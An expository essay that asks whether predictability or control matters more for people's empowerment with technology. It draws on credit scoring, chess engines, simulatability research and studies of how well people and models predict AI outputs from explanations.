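# Predictability and control as criteria of human empowerment with technology

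## The question and four kinds of case

Technology empowers a person when it increases what they can bring about, and disempowers them when it reduces it. A car lets its owner reach a town fifty miles away in an hour. An automated credit check can stop the same person from renting a flat there. People who feel weakened by a technological system tend to complain either that they cannot tell what it will do or that they have no say over what it does. These problems often occur together, but a person can have either one without the other. Does a person lose power chiefly because they cannot anticipate a system, or because they lack control over it?

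Several fields have studied this question, mostly without responding to one another. Political philosophers have written about power, psychologists about the sense of control, information theorists about how far an agent's actions can affect its surroundings, and interface designers and AI researchers about what users can foresee and override.

### Power to and power over

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) describes a dispute over which of two uses of the word "power" is basic. Thomas Hobbes and Hanna Pitkin understood power as power *to* do something. Hobbes defined a person's power as their present means of getting some future good, and Pitkin traced the word to the French *pouvoir* and the Latin *potere*, both meaning "to be able". Robert Dahl understood power as power *over* people, which someone has insofar as they can make others act differently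 from how they would have acted anyway. Some later writers treat power over people as one kind of ability, the ability to impose one's will, but Pitkin thought the two concepts too different to combine.

The philosopher of technology Brey (2007) takes the first of these views in *The Technological Construction of Social Power*. Brey defines "outcome power" as the ability to bring about events or states of affairs. "Control power" is a special form of outcome power, the ability to determine what happens to someone or something. Parents, for example, can determine whether a child gets sweets or watches television. On this view, a person can become empowered by gaining more means to reach their own goals or by getting better at resisting the power of others.

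The question here concerns "power to", and power over others matters as one of its causes. An employer who installs electronic surveillance gains power over the staff, who lose some of their ability to arrange the working day as they like. A road authority can do something similar through an object, such as a speed bump that slows drivers it never meets. Brey calls this delegated power. When a person cannot control a system, someone else may be controlling it.

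Power in this sense is also an ability, so someone can have it without using it. A user who never presses the stop button still has the power to stop the machine.

### The baseline

Whether someone has lost power can depend on which two situations are compared. Brey takes an example from the political theorist Langdon Winner. Tomato growers in California adopted a mechanical harvester that was most useful on large, concentrated farms. A small farm could harvest more cheaply with it than before and still lose out, because large farms saved far more and undercut it. The small farm had gained an ability compared with its own past, but its position had weakened relative to its competitors.

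Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, writes the comparison into a formula. The setting is a person who takes advice from an AI system that can do nothing except talk. In slightly simplified notation, the person's disempowerment at time $t$ is

$$\mathrm{Dis}_t = V^{\text{alone}} - \mathbb{E}[V_t]$$

where $V^{\text{alone}}$ is what the person, as they were at the start, could have attained with no adviser, and $\mathbb{E}[V_t]$ is what they can expect to attain after $t$ rounds of living with one. Both terms use the person's original goals.

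Oberman's example is a driver who asks an assistant for directions. The assistant is usually right, so the driver stops checking, and a year later could not work out the route alone. An example with invented numbers shows why the baseline needs care. Suppose the driver used to arrive on time on 90 mornings out of 100 and now arrives on time on 95 with the assistant. The formula gives −5, which counts as a gain. But Oberman defines a person's power as what they can *guarantee*, whatever the adviser says. If the driver now follows the advice on 80% of mornings, and bad advice would make them late on every one of those, they can guarantee arriving on time on only 0.2 × 90 = 18 mornings, 72 fewer than before.

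Oberman concedes that the fixed baseline has a weakness, because unaided skill fades with disuse but the formula always compares the driver with the person who once knew the way. *Who's in Charge? (2026)*, a study of conversations with AI assistants, defines "situational disempowerment" by outcomes rather than capacities. Someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but gains access to GPS has not lost power in this sense, as long as they can still see the world accurately and act on their own values. By that standard, the driver who has forgotten the way may not have lost power either.

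Both yardsticks are reasonable, but they measure different things, so anyone who claims that a system disempowers people has to say what they are comparing against. The comparison could be with the person's own past, the same person today without the system, other people, or a different design of the same system. The last is often the natural comparison for a rejected loan applicant, because applicants usually want a different credit check rather than none.

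### Predicting a system and controlling it

*Predictability* is how accurately a given person can anticipate a system's behaviour, by whatever method. It depends on both the person and the system, so a daily commuter can predict traffic lights that baffle a visitor. It also differs from the feeling of being able to predict. *Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) reports an experiment that measured both, using 200 people and a program that classified the sentiment of texts. When the program behaved more randomly, people predicted it less accurately but did not perceive it as less predictable.

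*Simulatability* is narrower than predictability. It is how well a person can work out a system's behaviour by running a model of it in their head. A passenger who reads "8:14" off a departure board can predict when the train will leave without simulating anything.

*Control over a system* is the ability to make it behave one way rather than another, which includes stopping it. For AI systems, *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) describes control as the ability to direct, oversee, intervene in and override what the system does.

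*Control over outcomes* is the ability to set goals and reliably reach them, with or without control over any particular system. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control in general similarly, but adds that the goal must not be something that is certain to happen anyway. Nobody controls the sunrise, for example, even though everyone can count on it. The paper also gives the example of a farmer who has a great harvest but stays hungry because he cannot cook, so control over one thing may not be enough to get the outcome a person wants.

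All four depend on who the person is, and the most important division is between the *user*, who operates a system, and the *subject*, who is affected by its decisions. In a case before the EU's highest court, a mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month, based on an automated credit assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The operator was the user, and the customer was the subject, who did not receive meaningful information about the logic behind the assessment. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the judges held that the firm must explain which personal data it used, and how, well enough for the customer to understand the decision and challenge it. They suggested that it might help to say how far different data would have changed the result, and said that handing over the algorithm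 alone would not be enough. Understanding a decision bears on predictability, and challenging it is a first step towards control.

"User" here means someone who operates the technology, which is narrower than the everyday sense. A rail passenger rides trains but does not operate the railway, and so is a subject of its timetable. One person can be both user and subject, like the driver who operates the directions assistant and then goes where it directs.

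### Four cases

Because predictability and control can come apart, there are four combinations, and an ordinary example fits each.

| System and person | Can the person predict it? | Can the person control it? |
|---|---|---|
| A kettle and its owner | Yes | Yes |
| A railway timetable and a passenger | Yes | No |
| A chess engine and its user | No | Yes |
| A secret credit score and an applicant | No | No |

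The kettle is the easy case. Its owner knows that the water will boil a few minutes after they press the switch, and that pressing it again will stop the kettle. They don't need to understand the thermostat. But a kettle can do very little, so being able to predict and control it almost perfectly only gives its owner hot water.

In the timetable case, assume that the trains run on time. The passenger knows when the 8:14 will leave and can plan a job, a school run and a dentist's appointment around it, but cannot make it leave at 8:20. Brey describes a village in the same position after running water replaces its well. The villagers gain a convenience and come to depend on the waterworks, which becomes a power relation only if the company has the will and the means to exploit their dependence. A town with one railway line similarly depends on the operator. Passengers can rely on the 8:14 only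 until the operator drops it, which could happen in thirty years or at the next timetable change.

The user of a chess engine, a program that searches for good moves, has a lot of control over it but usually cannot predict which move it will choose. *UCI engine communication*, from the documentation of python-chess, a software library for running such programs, describes commands that let a user restrict the search to a list of chosen moves, limit its depth or time, or tell the engine to stop. Stockfish, one of the best-known engines, plays better than any human, and one version has passed 4000 on some lists of Elo ratings, the scale that chess players use to compare strength. Anyone who could reliably predict the moves of such an engine could play as well as it does by making those moves. An amateur can often guess an obvious recapture, and can be nearly certain that the engine would beat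 any human opponent, but cannot anticipate its move in positions where the choice is hard.

For years, banks, landlords, employers and insurers in the United States could see a person's FICO score, a number from 300 to above 800 that often determined the price of a loan, but the person could not. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Borrowers, Get Set to Learn Your Credit Score*, contracts between the scoring firm, lenders and credit bureaus forbade disclosure, and an online lender lost its access to credit data after showing scores to more than 20,000 customers. It was easy to guess that late payments affected the score, but harder to guess that people with six or seven credit cards might score better than people with one or none. An applicant who fell below a lender's cut-off, say 620, could face higher rates and fees without ever learning the number. Applicants could influence their scores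 by paying their bills, but they could not see the effect and had no way to adjust what they did in response.

A system can also move from one row of the table to another. Germany's main credit bureau, SCHUFA, now calculates its score from twelve criteria, each worth a number of points that consumers can add up themselves on a scale from 100 to 999. Fiedler (2026), in *Neuer SCHUFA-Score*, reported the launch in March 2026. On paper, this moves the system from the row for the secret score to the row for the timetable, because applicants can work out their result but cannot change the formula.

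vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a review of cases by the federation of German consumer organisations, describes people whose scores fell at the changeover to the new score although their finances and payment habits had stayed the same. One had more than €300,000 in readily available money, no debts and a score of 695. Some still could not find out which factors had lowered their rating. Others understood the criteria but resented them, and felt forced to think about their score before switching to a cheaper bank or electricity supplier. The federation selected striking cases, so they don't show how common such experiences are. They do show that people can still complain that they can't tell what affects their score, or that they have no say, under a system designed to be transparent.

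### Three possible answers

One answer is that predictability matters more than control. People get most of what they want by planning, and they can plan around almost anything they can foresee, including things they will never control, such as tides, winters and train timetables. A control is little use for planning if nobody can foresee its effects.

A rival answer is that control matters most. On this view, someone who can foresee a decision but not change it only has advance notice, which may help a little or not at all. The passenger's comfortable mornings depend on somebody else's choices, and some political philosophers would add that such dependence can be a form of domination.

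The third answer is that neither predictability nor control is primary, because each matters only for what it lets people achieve. On this view, whether a person would gain more from predicting a system or from controlling it depends on the goal, the system and what else the person can do.

"Primary" can mean that lacking one condition usually leaves people worse off than lacking the other, which is an empirical question. It can also mean that one condition has value only as a means to the other, which has to be decided by argument because surveys can't settle it.

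The kettle and the secret score do little to decide between the answers, because each has both conditions or neither. The timetable and the chess engine are more useful, because the passenger is better off if predictability is primary and the chess player is better off if control is. That comparison is fair only if the stakes are equal, since someone can lose a job by missing a train, while a surprising chess move has no such consequence. Experimenters can come closer to a fair test by varying the two conditions within one task. *Controllable Complementarity* (2025) did this with AI teammates, and participants overwhelmingly preferred the ones they could control, even when performance was the same. They also cared more about predictability when they had control, and were more bothered when a teammate departed from settings they had chosen themselves. These findings are about preferences,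 though, and people can like having control even if it doesn't let them do any more.

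## Predictability and simulatability

Predicting a system can mean foreseeing its individual steps, the rule behind those steps, or the result they lead to, and a person can foresee one of these without the others. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Intelligence* gives an everyday example. A friend drives a visitor to the airport through a city the visitor doesn't know. The visitor cannot say which way the car will go at each junction, but is confident that it will reach the airport. This confidence doesn't require a map, or even knowing where the drive begins. It does require knowing that the friend wants the visitor to catch the flight, can plan a route and knows the city.

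Yudkowsky contrasts the drive with a coin that lies heads up on a table and turns over once a minute. It shows heads after any even number of minutes, so anyone can work out that it will show heads after a hundred minutes and tails after thirty-seven. Knowing the rule is enough to predict every step and the result. A chess engine differs from the drive and the coin. Its programmers know the procedure it uses to pick a move, but they usually can't predict its next move.

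*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) uses a chess computer to distinguish three ways of predicting a machine's behavior. From the "design stance", a person follows the program's instructions and assumes the machine works. From the "physical stance", they trace the activity in its circuits, which is hopeless for a whole game but is the only way to foresee a breakdown ("It won't work with all that flood water in it"). From the "intentional stance", they work out the best move given the machine's goal and information, and expect the machine to make it. Dennett thought the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance, so an opponent's best hope was to treat the machine like a rational player, although this method fails whenever the program has a weakness.

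### Why an engine's wins are easier to predict than its moves

Foreseeing a strong chess engine's moves would require playing as well as it does, so a weaker player has to rely on expectations about the outcome instead. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, describes how a person grows less confident about a program's exact actions and more confident about the outcome as the program becomes more capable than the person. The programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, gave up the ability to foresee its moves, but they knew it would steer the game towards positions that were good for it. The term is named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who tried to write a story about greater-than-human intelligence and was told in a rejection letter that nobody could.

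The argument that predicting an engine means matching it needs some qualifications. It doesn't apply to noughts and crosses, where people can learn perfect play and no program can improve on it. A person could also reproduce an engine's moves by working through its program with pencil and paper, as a commenter on Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* points out, but if the engine examined a million positions a second for one minute and the person needed ten seconds for each, finding its move would take about nineteen years. And if an engine always answers the same moves in the same way, a player who has recorded one game can predict every move in a replay of it without being any stronger in a new position. So the argument applies only to someone who can name the engine's move in any position, unaided and at the speed of the game.

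Predicting the next move and predicting the winner also require different knowledge. Arbital illustrates this with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. On each turn, a player assigns a probability to every move that Deep Blue might make. Even a novice can do this without being overconfident, for instance by giving 5% to each of twenty legal moves. RandomBlue then picks its move at random according to these probabilities. The player therefore has the same expectations about both programs' next moves, but expects to lose to Deep Blue and has a much better chance against RandomBlue.

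A surprising move means something different in each case. If Deep Blue plays a move $z$, then

$$V(z) > V(y) \quad \text{for every other legal move } y,$$

where $V$ is the program's own estimate of how good a move is for its chances of winning. A player who thought $z$ was poor should suspect that they have missed something. When RandomBlue plays $z$, the lottery has probably just landed on a bad move. In principle, a player with unlimited computing power could work out the likely winner from the probabilities alone, by following them through every possible game. Real players can't do this, so they rely on knowing what the program aims at and how good it is. Yudkowsky adds that someone too weak to tell Kasparov from an ordinary grandmaster would guess the same next move for both, and still expect Kasparov to win a game between them.

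The player can still say something about moves. Dennett (1991), *Real Patterns*, says in a footnote that the intentional stance can usually eliminate "only ninety percent" of the legal moves. This is an offhand estimate, but it gives a sense of scale. With twenty legal moves, two would remain. Someone who picked the right one half the time would predict all forty of an engine's moves in about one game in a trillion, though they could predict the winner almost every time.

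### Predictable to whom, how far ahead and how precisely

Whether a chess engine's moves are unpredictable depends on the observer. *Vingean Agency*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that this unpredictability vanishes once the observer understands more than the system does. The same person may also have to switch methods of prediction as the gap in ability changes, and *Relative Abstracted Agency* arranges these methods on a scale. An amateur who predicts that Stockfish will win relies only on its goal. A competent player facing Stockfish at a setting they can sometimes beat asks what they would do in its place. Kasparov could go further against Deep Blue because he had a model of its weaknesses. He offered it material to steer it into the slower, strategic positions he thought it handled badly.

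Predictability also depends on how far ahead a person needs to look. Looking further ahead makes the individual steps of a process harder to predict, but sometimes makes its result easier to predict. AI Impacts, a research group, calculates that uncertainty about a pinball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits one of the machine's discs. After twelve bounces, it has grown by a factor of $5^{12}$, or roughly 244 million, which turns an error the width of an atom into one of about two centimetres, the size of the discs themselves. Measuring the ball's position five times more precisely would extend the prediction by only one bounce. Nobody can predict where the ball will be after twenty bounces, but any player knows that it will end up at the bottom of the table.

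The precision a person needs depends on what they want to do. Dennett (1991) printed rows of alternating black and white bars with varying amounts of random noise. "Bars with 25% noise" is a complete description for someone who only wants to know the pattern, but someone who wants to know whether the fifty-seventh dot is black needs a list of the exceptions. Similarly, "the train leaves at about quarter past eight" is good enough for planning a morning but not for making a two-minute connection.

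People often describe predictable systems as regular, reliable or transparent, but a system can have any of these properties and still surprise them:

- *Regularity.* The "random" numbers in most computers come from a short fixed procedure. As Dennett (1991) points out, anyone who has the procedure can generate the same series, but to everyone else the numbers look random.
- *Reliability.* Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, use this word for reaching a certain level of performance when conditions vary. A chess engine does this very well, and its moves still surprise people. Conversely, a car that never starts in a frost is unreliable, but its owner knows to book a taxi.
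- *Transparency.* *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) gives the example of a program that puts each new case in the same class as the most similar case on file. Anyone can understand this procedure. But if there are a million cases on file, nobody could carry it out in their head.

### What counts as simulating a system

The last example shows why researchers needed a stricter idea than transparency. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) calls a machine-learning model simulatable if a person can contemplate the whole model at once. In practice, the person should be able to take the input and the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and do every calculation needed for a prediction in a "reasonable" time.

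A small lending rule, invented for illustration, passes easily:

1. If the applicant has missed a payment in the past year, refuse the loan.
2. Otherwise, if they earn at least €2,000 a month, approve it.
3. Otherwise, approve it only if the loan is under €1,000.

Most adults could learn this in a minute and apply it to anyone.

Lipton argues that a model can be too complex for a person to simulate because of its total size or the amount of calculation behind one prediction. The two can differ enormously. Suppose a lender uses a decision tree that is twenty yes-or-no questions deep. Each applicant answers only twenty questions, but the full tree has more than a million possible endings. An applicant with the tree on paper could trace their own result in a few minutes, but nobody could hold the whole tree in mind and say how it treats people in general. Lipton concludes that no type of model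 is inherently simulatable, and that a compact neural network can be easier to grasp than a deep tree or an unwieldy list of rules. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a comparison of models meant to be understandable, limits the depth of its standard decision trees to keep them simulatable.

"Reasonable" time is a matter of opinion, as Lipton admits, but human minds are limited enough that estimates of it differ by only a few orders of magnitude. Large neural networks fall far outside that range. If a network has a billion weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and performs one multiplication per weight for each decision, a person taking ten seconds per multiplication would need more than three hundred years to check a single output.

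Doshi-Velez and Kim turn the idea into experimental tasks. In *forward simulation*, a person sees an explanation and an input and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In *counterfactual simulation*, they see an explanation, an input and an output, and must say what would need to change for the model to give a different output. Suppose an applicant with no missed payments earns €1,800 a month and wants to borrow €1,500. A person doing forward simulation of the lending rule would predict a refusal. A person doing counterfactual simulation would say that the applicant needs to earn €200 more or ask for less than €1,000, which is the kind of answer rejected applicants usually want.

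Doshi-Velez and Kim allow for variants of the counterfactual task, and later researchers often use one in which the experimenter makes the change and the person states the new output. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), a predictor sees a model's answer $y$ to a question $x$, and has to forecast its answer to an altered question $x'$. The predictor makes one forecast without an explanation $e$ of the original answer and one with it:

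$$\hat{y}_1 = P(x, y, x') \qquad\qquad \hat{y}_2 = P(x, y, e, x')$$

If the second forecast is right more often than the first, the explanation has helped.

Forward simulation and counterfactual simulation require somewhat different knowledge. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) compared types of explanation partly by modelling how people would use them. Explanations that stayed stable when the input changed a little worked best for counterfactual simulation, while short explanations that mentioned few factors worked best for forward simulation under time pressure.

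None of these tasks measures how a person reaches their answer. Someone could pass a forward simulation test by noticing that the model nearly always outputs "yes". So a high score shows that the person can predict the model on the test inputs, but it is only indirect evidence that they can simulate it.

### Whether each implies the other

Someone who can accurately simulate a system can usually predict what it will do if they know the inputs, the simulation finishes before the event, and the system works as designed. An applicant who knows the lending rule by heart will still be wrong about the decision if the lender's file mistakenly records a missed payment. Predictions made from Dennett's design stance assume that the system works as designed, so they don't account for breakdowns. Even when all three conditions hold, the simulation gives only the system's outputs and not everything that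 follows from them, so an applicant can use the lending rule to predict who will get a loan but not who will repay it.

Simulatability requires accurate predictions, because people can be completely confident in a wrong mental model. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) studied models that explain their answers in ordinary language. It measured how often the conclusions people drew from an explanation matched what the model did on a new question. The researchers classed a question as "unsimulatable" if the explanation implied no answer to it. In one example, a model explains that a monkey would not outlive a human because people live for about eighty years on average. A reader can't tell from this what the model would say about a tortoise.

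People can predict a system without being able to simulate it themselves, as the passenger with a departure board does. They can also rely on its track record. Suppose that the billion-weight network filters a person's email and has let through all of the last 200 messages from their bank. A filter that blocked 1.5% of such messages would have only about a 5% chance of letting all 200 through, so the person can be fairly sure that the next one will arrive. People can also use a second machine. A chess player with a copy of a deterministic engine can learn each move in advance by running the copy for the same number of steps, and in some cases there may be no quicker way. According to a comment on *Vingean Agency*, running a large AI model might likewise be the only way to find out what it will do, even if an observer could see everything inside it.

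Simulatability is one of several ways to make a technology predictable, and often not the easiest. For example, a train passenger who had to model the railway's staffing and signals before each journey would be worse off than one with a timetable.

### What simulation adds

The other routes work best when future cases resemble past ones. The email user's estimate holds only if the bank keeps sending similar messages. If the bank redesigns its emails or starts sending them from a new address, the record of 200 deliveries is of little use for predicting what the filter will do. Someone who could simulate the filter could work out in their head how it would treat the new message before the bank sent it.

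More testing helps only up to a point. Doshi-Velez and Kim observe that testers can almost never test a complex system completely, because they cannot list every situation in which it might fail. Even a rule that takes only thirty yes-or-no facts about a person has more than a billion possible inputs, and checking one every second would take thirty-four years. A person who understands a simple rule doesn't have to check every combination, because they can see that most of the facts make no difference to any given case.

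Simulating a model can also help people foresee when its predictions will stop being accurate. Lipton recounts a case in which researchers trained a model on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The model rated patients with asthma as *less* likely to die than others, which was true in the records because doctors had treated them more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, patients with asthma would have received less of the treatment that had kept them alive, and the prediction would have stopped being true. The model's accuracy on past patients did not reveal this. Someone able to simulate the model could have seen that asthma lowered its risk estimate, but they would have recognized the danger only if they also knew how hospitals treat these patients.

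The same ability can put other people at a disadvantage. Lipton points out that borrowers can improve their credit scores without becoming any more likely to repay. Someone who owes €1,000 on a card with a €2,000 limit can go from using half of their credit to using a quarter by persuading the bank to raise the limit to €4,000. A borrower who understands the score well enough to work this out has some influence over it. If many people do the same, lenders can predict repayment less accurately from the score.

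### Are simulatable systems too simple to be useful?

If a person can work out everything a system will do, they may not need the system. Lipton similarly notes that some arguments against "black box" models seem to rule out any model that could match or surpass human abilities on complex tasks. For example, a doctor who insisted on checking every step of a diagnosis in their head could not use a program that diagnoses better than they can.

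A system that its users can simulate may be of little use to them, but only if they need it to make better judgments than they can. A crane operator can predict every movement of the crane and still can't lift ten tonnes without it. A system can also be useful because it is fast and doesn't tire, since a clerk who could apply a lending rule to one applicant would not want to do it for a hundred thousand. Loan applicants don't use a credit check to think for them, so they lose nothing if it is simple enough to simulate, unless a simpler check makes more mistakes about people like them.

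People want chess engines, medical models and some other systems because these systems find what people can't. For these, a coarser mental model may be enough, one that covers the system's results or limits but not its steps. Chess players already expect an engine's suggested move to be strong without knowing what it will be. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, adds that a novice who can't imagine everything a chess program might do on the board still knows that it won't knock over the board.

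Coarse models also have weaknesses. A model of results depends on knowing the system's goal and trusting its competence. The visitor in the car will be badly wrong about the airport if the friend has other plans, and may find out late because they can't judge the turns. A commenter on *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an essay about Dennett's idea, also asks why anyone should expect an AI system to keep acting as its apparent goal suggests in circumstances unlike any that people have observed. The redesigned email raised the same problem, and with an AI system nobody can check the prediction by simulating the system in their head.

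Knowledge of a system's limits can hold up better, because it may not depend on the system's goals. The novice is sure about the board because the program has no way to touch it. But that certainty depends on the setup. If someone connects the same program to a robot arm, the novice needs a new model of what it can do, even though it plays the same chess.

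## How well people anticipate AI systems

Researchers measure how well people anticipate an AI system by asking them to predict what it will do and comparing their predictions with what it does. Early experiments used small models, some simple enough to work through by hand, while recent ones use language models, which are too complex for that. Some recent experiments also replace the human predictor with a second AI model, so their results may not apply to people.

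### Early experiments, 2018 to 2023

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested the predictions that simple models are easier to simulate than complicated ones, and visible models easier than hidden ones, in four experiments with 3,800 people in total. In the first, 1,250 people estimated the prices of apartments in New York. Four groups had help from a model, a formula that multiplied each of an apartment's features by a fixed amount and added up the results, while a fifth group had none. The model used either two features (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight, and participants saw either the whole formula or only its estimates. Participants with a model guessed each estimate before seeing it.

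Seeing the model's formula helped people predict its estimates only when the formula was simple. People who saw the two-feature formula guessed best and those who saw the eight-feature formula guessed worst, even though all four versions of the model gave the same estimates for the apartments in question.

Being able to predict the model didn't help people use it either. The group that best predicted the model's estimates priced ordinary apartments no more accurately than the others who had a model, and would have done better on average by copying its estimates. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. In a later experiment, the researchers added a note pointing out unusual apartments, and the difference almost disappeared. This suggests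 the numbers in the formula had drawn people's attention away from the odd layout.

In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked 1,000 people to run models on particular inputs. The more operations a model needed, the less accurately people worked out its output or how a small change to the input would affect it.

For larger models, researchers give people explanations instead and check whether their predictions improve. The resulting scores are easy to misread. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lender's model approves 70 of 100 applicants. A person predicts 62 of the decisions correctly without explanations and 74 with them. The gain from the explanations is

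$$0.74 - 0.62 = 0.12$$

or 12 percentage points. But someone who knew nothing about the applicants and always guessed "approve" would get 70 right. Without explanations, the person did worse than this rule, and with them they beat it by only 4 points. The other 8 points could have come from learning that the model approves most people.

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) asked 32 students to predict the outputs of two neural networks. One classified excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other classified people as earning more or less than $50,000 a year. They chose the examples so that students could not score well by always guessing the same output or always giving the correct answer. Either strategy would score 50%, the second because the networks were wrong on half of the examples.

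Without explanations, the students predicted 63% of the outputs for reviews and 71% for incomes. The researchers then tried five kinds of explanation. LIME, which lists the features that pushed an output one way or the other, raised accuracy on incomes by 11 points. Explanations that pointed to a similar known example raised accuracy by about 10 points when students had to predict the effect of an edit. The remaining results were inconclusive. The paper makes twenty such comparisons, so one would probably look significant by chance even if no explanation worked. The students also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for an output, but these ratings did not predict whether they would get the next answer right.

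In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, people read explanations by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and then inferred the models' answers to related yes-or-no questions. They were right about 80% of the time on the questions that the explanation seemed to settle, which were a little under 60% of the total. The study did not measure how well people would have done without explanations.

In one example, GPT-4 explained that it might be hard to find a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork, but when asked whether it was hard to find pork belly there, it answered no. The explanation was sensible and correct, but it didn't predict the model's second answer. Across the study, how convincing people found an explanation had almost no correlation with how well it predicted the model's other answers.

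### Guessing what a model can do

Most users don't study explanations. They try a system on a few questions and form a view of what else it can do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this step from one answer to another the *human generalisation function*. They write it as

$$b(x \mid x', f)$$

which is how likely a person thinks it is that model $f$ will answer question $x$ correctly, after seeing how it answered question $x'$.

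In one study, researchers asked people online how likely a language model was to get a question right, showed them its answer to a different question, and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 of these judgments, using questions from 79 tasks that ranged from law and economics to logic puzzles. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate, so the researchers trained a program to look for pairs that would change it. By the program's estimates, seeing a wrong answer has a 46% chance of changing someone's estimate for another question, compared with 32% for a right answer.

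These guesses matter because they determine what people use a model for. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can only do arithmetic, and a second that can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable calculus. The second model is at least as good on every question. But a user who sees it solve a hard calculus problem may trust it with all three subjects. If these come up equally often, the model will get two-thirds of the questions right. A user who correctly sees the first model as a calculator will give it only arithmetic, and it will get every question right.

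Llama-2 70B, a model from 2023, correctly tracked which players had swapped positions in a soccer match. This made people more confident that it would answer a nearly identical question correctly, but it got that one wrong.

Vafa and colleagues also compared eight models and concluded, on thin evidence, that larger ones can give people false confidence when mistakes are costly. When the imagined user needed to be 99% sure before relying on a model, GPT-4 scored worst, but all eight scores lay between 0.379 and 0.392. When 50% confidence was enough, GPT-4 scored best by a clear margin. The program, which had learned from the survey, also simulated the users.

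Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) found in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* that questions people find easy were generally easier for models too. But no range of questions was easy enough that users could count on the larger models to answer correctly, so the difficulty people see in a question is only a loose guide to whether a model will fail on it.

Those models are now more than two years old, and their successors make far fewer mistakes, but the remaining mistakes aren't necessarily easier to foresee. *Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations* compared how difficult more than 6,000 exam questions were for medical students and for AI models. The correlation was 0.32 for one part of the exam and 0.33 for the other. A question's difficulty for students therefore accounts for only about a tenth of the variation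 in its difficulty for the models, which makes it a weak guide to where the models will go wrong.

### Explanations from newer language models

The models of 2025 and 2026 write much better explanations than GPT-3.5 did, so they might also be better guides to their own behaviour. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model judged a case, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. A language model then predicted the tested model's answer to a similar case, usually one that differed in one or two details, first without seeing the explanation and then with it. The study used 7,000 pairs of cases.

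Mayne and colleagues report the gain as a share of the largest gain possible:

$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

where $A$ is the predictors' accuracy. For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.05%, so the normalised gain was 9.55/27.5, or about 35%. In other words, the explanations removed about a third of the errors. Across the 18 models, the figure ranged from 11% to 37%.

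This measure does not account for how often someone would be right by always guessing the most common output. The person in the lending example would score 12/38, or 32%, despite barely beating someone who always guessed "approve". This problem may affect the results for Qwen 3 0.6B, the smallest model in the study, which almost always gave the same answer. Someone who always predicted that answer should have beaten the AI predictors, which were right 66% of the time without explanations and 70% with them.

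The researchers also tested whether it mattered that an explanation came from the model itself, by replacing it with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations helped slightly more. For the GPT-5 models, the normalised gain was 36% with their own explanations and 32% with those from other models. So most of the benefit came from a competent explanation of why someone might give that answer, and a smaller part from any information specific to the model.

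Explanations also helped much more on some subjects than on others, with a normalised gain of 43% on diabetes cases but only 6% on moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let the car continue towards four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men. Between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

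People gained much less in a smaller study. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. The volunteers first saw its answer to a related question, and later its explanation as well. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, which is about 14 more correct predictions in 700 and could easily be chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

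Schuff and colleagues observed the reverse, a program that became less predictable without people noticing. In both experiments, how predictable a system felt was a poor guide to how well people predicted it. Some of the volunteers' written comments show how this can happen. One volunteer read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and concluded that the model would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth cite this as a case where a persuasive detail had no bearing on the model's next answer.

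The explanations helped most when the new question contained extra facts, raising the volunteers' accuracy on these from 76% to 82%. The volunteers did worst when the question reversed an assumption, as in "if there were no king of France but a president instead". They got 36% of those right without explanations and 40% with them, both below the 50% expected from guessing. The explanations often left out the changed condition.

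The two studies are compatible because they used different questions, models and predictors. But AI predictors showed the larger gains, and the human result is for GPT-4, a model from 2023. Together the studies give good evidence that newer models' explanations contain useful information, but they show little about how much of it people can use.

### Using AI to predict AI

A user who doesn't understand an AI system could still rely on a program that forecasts what the system will do. Such programs would be most useful if they predicted better than people do.

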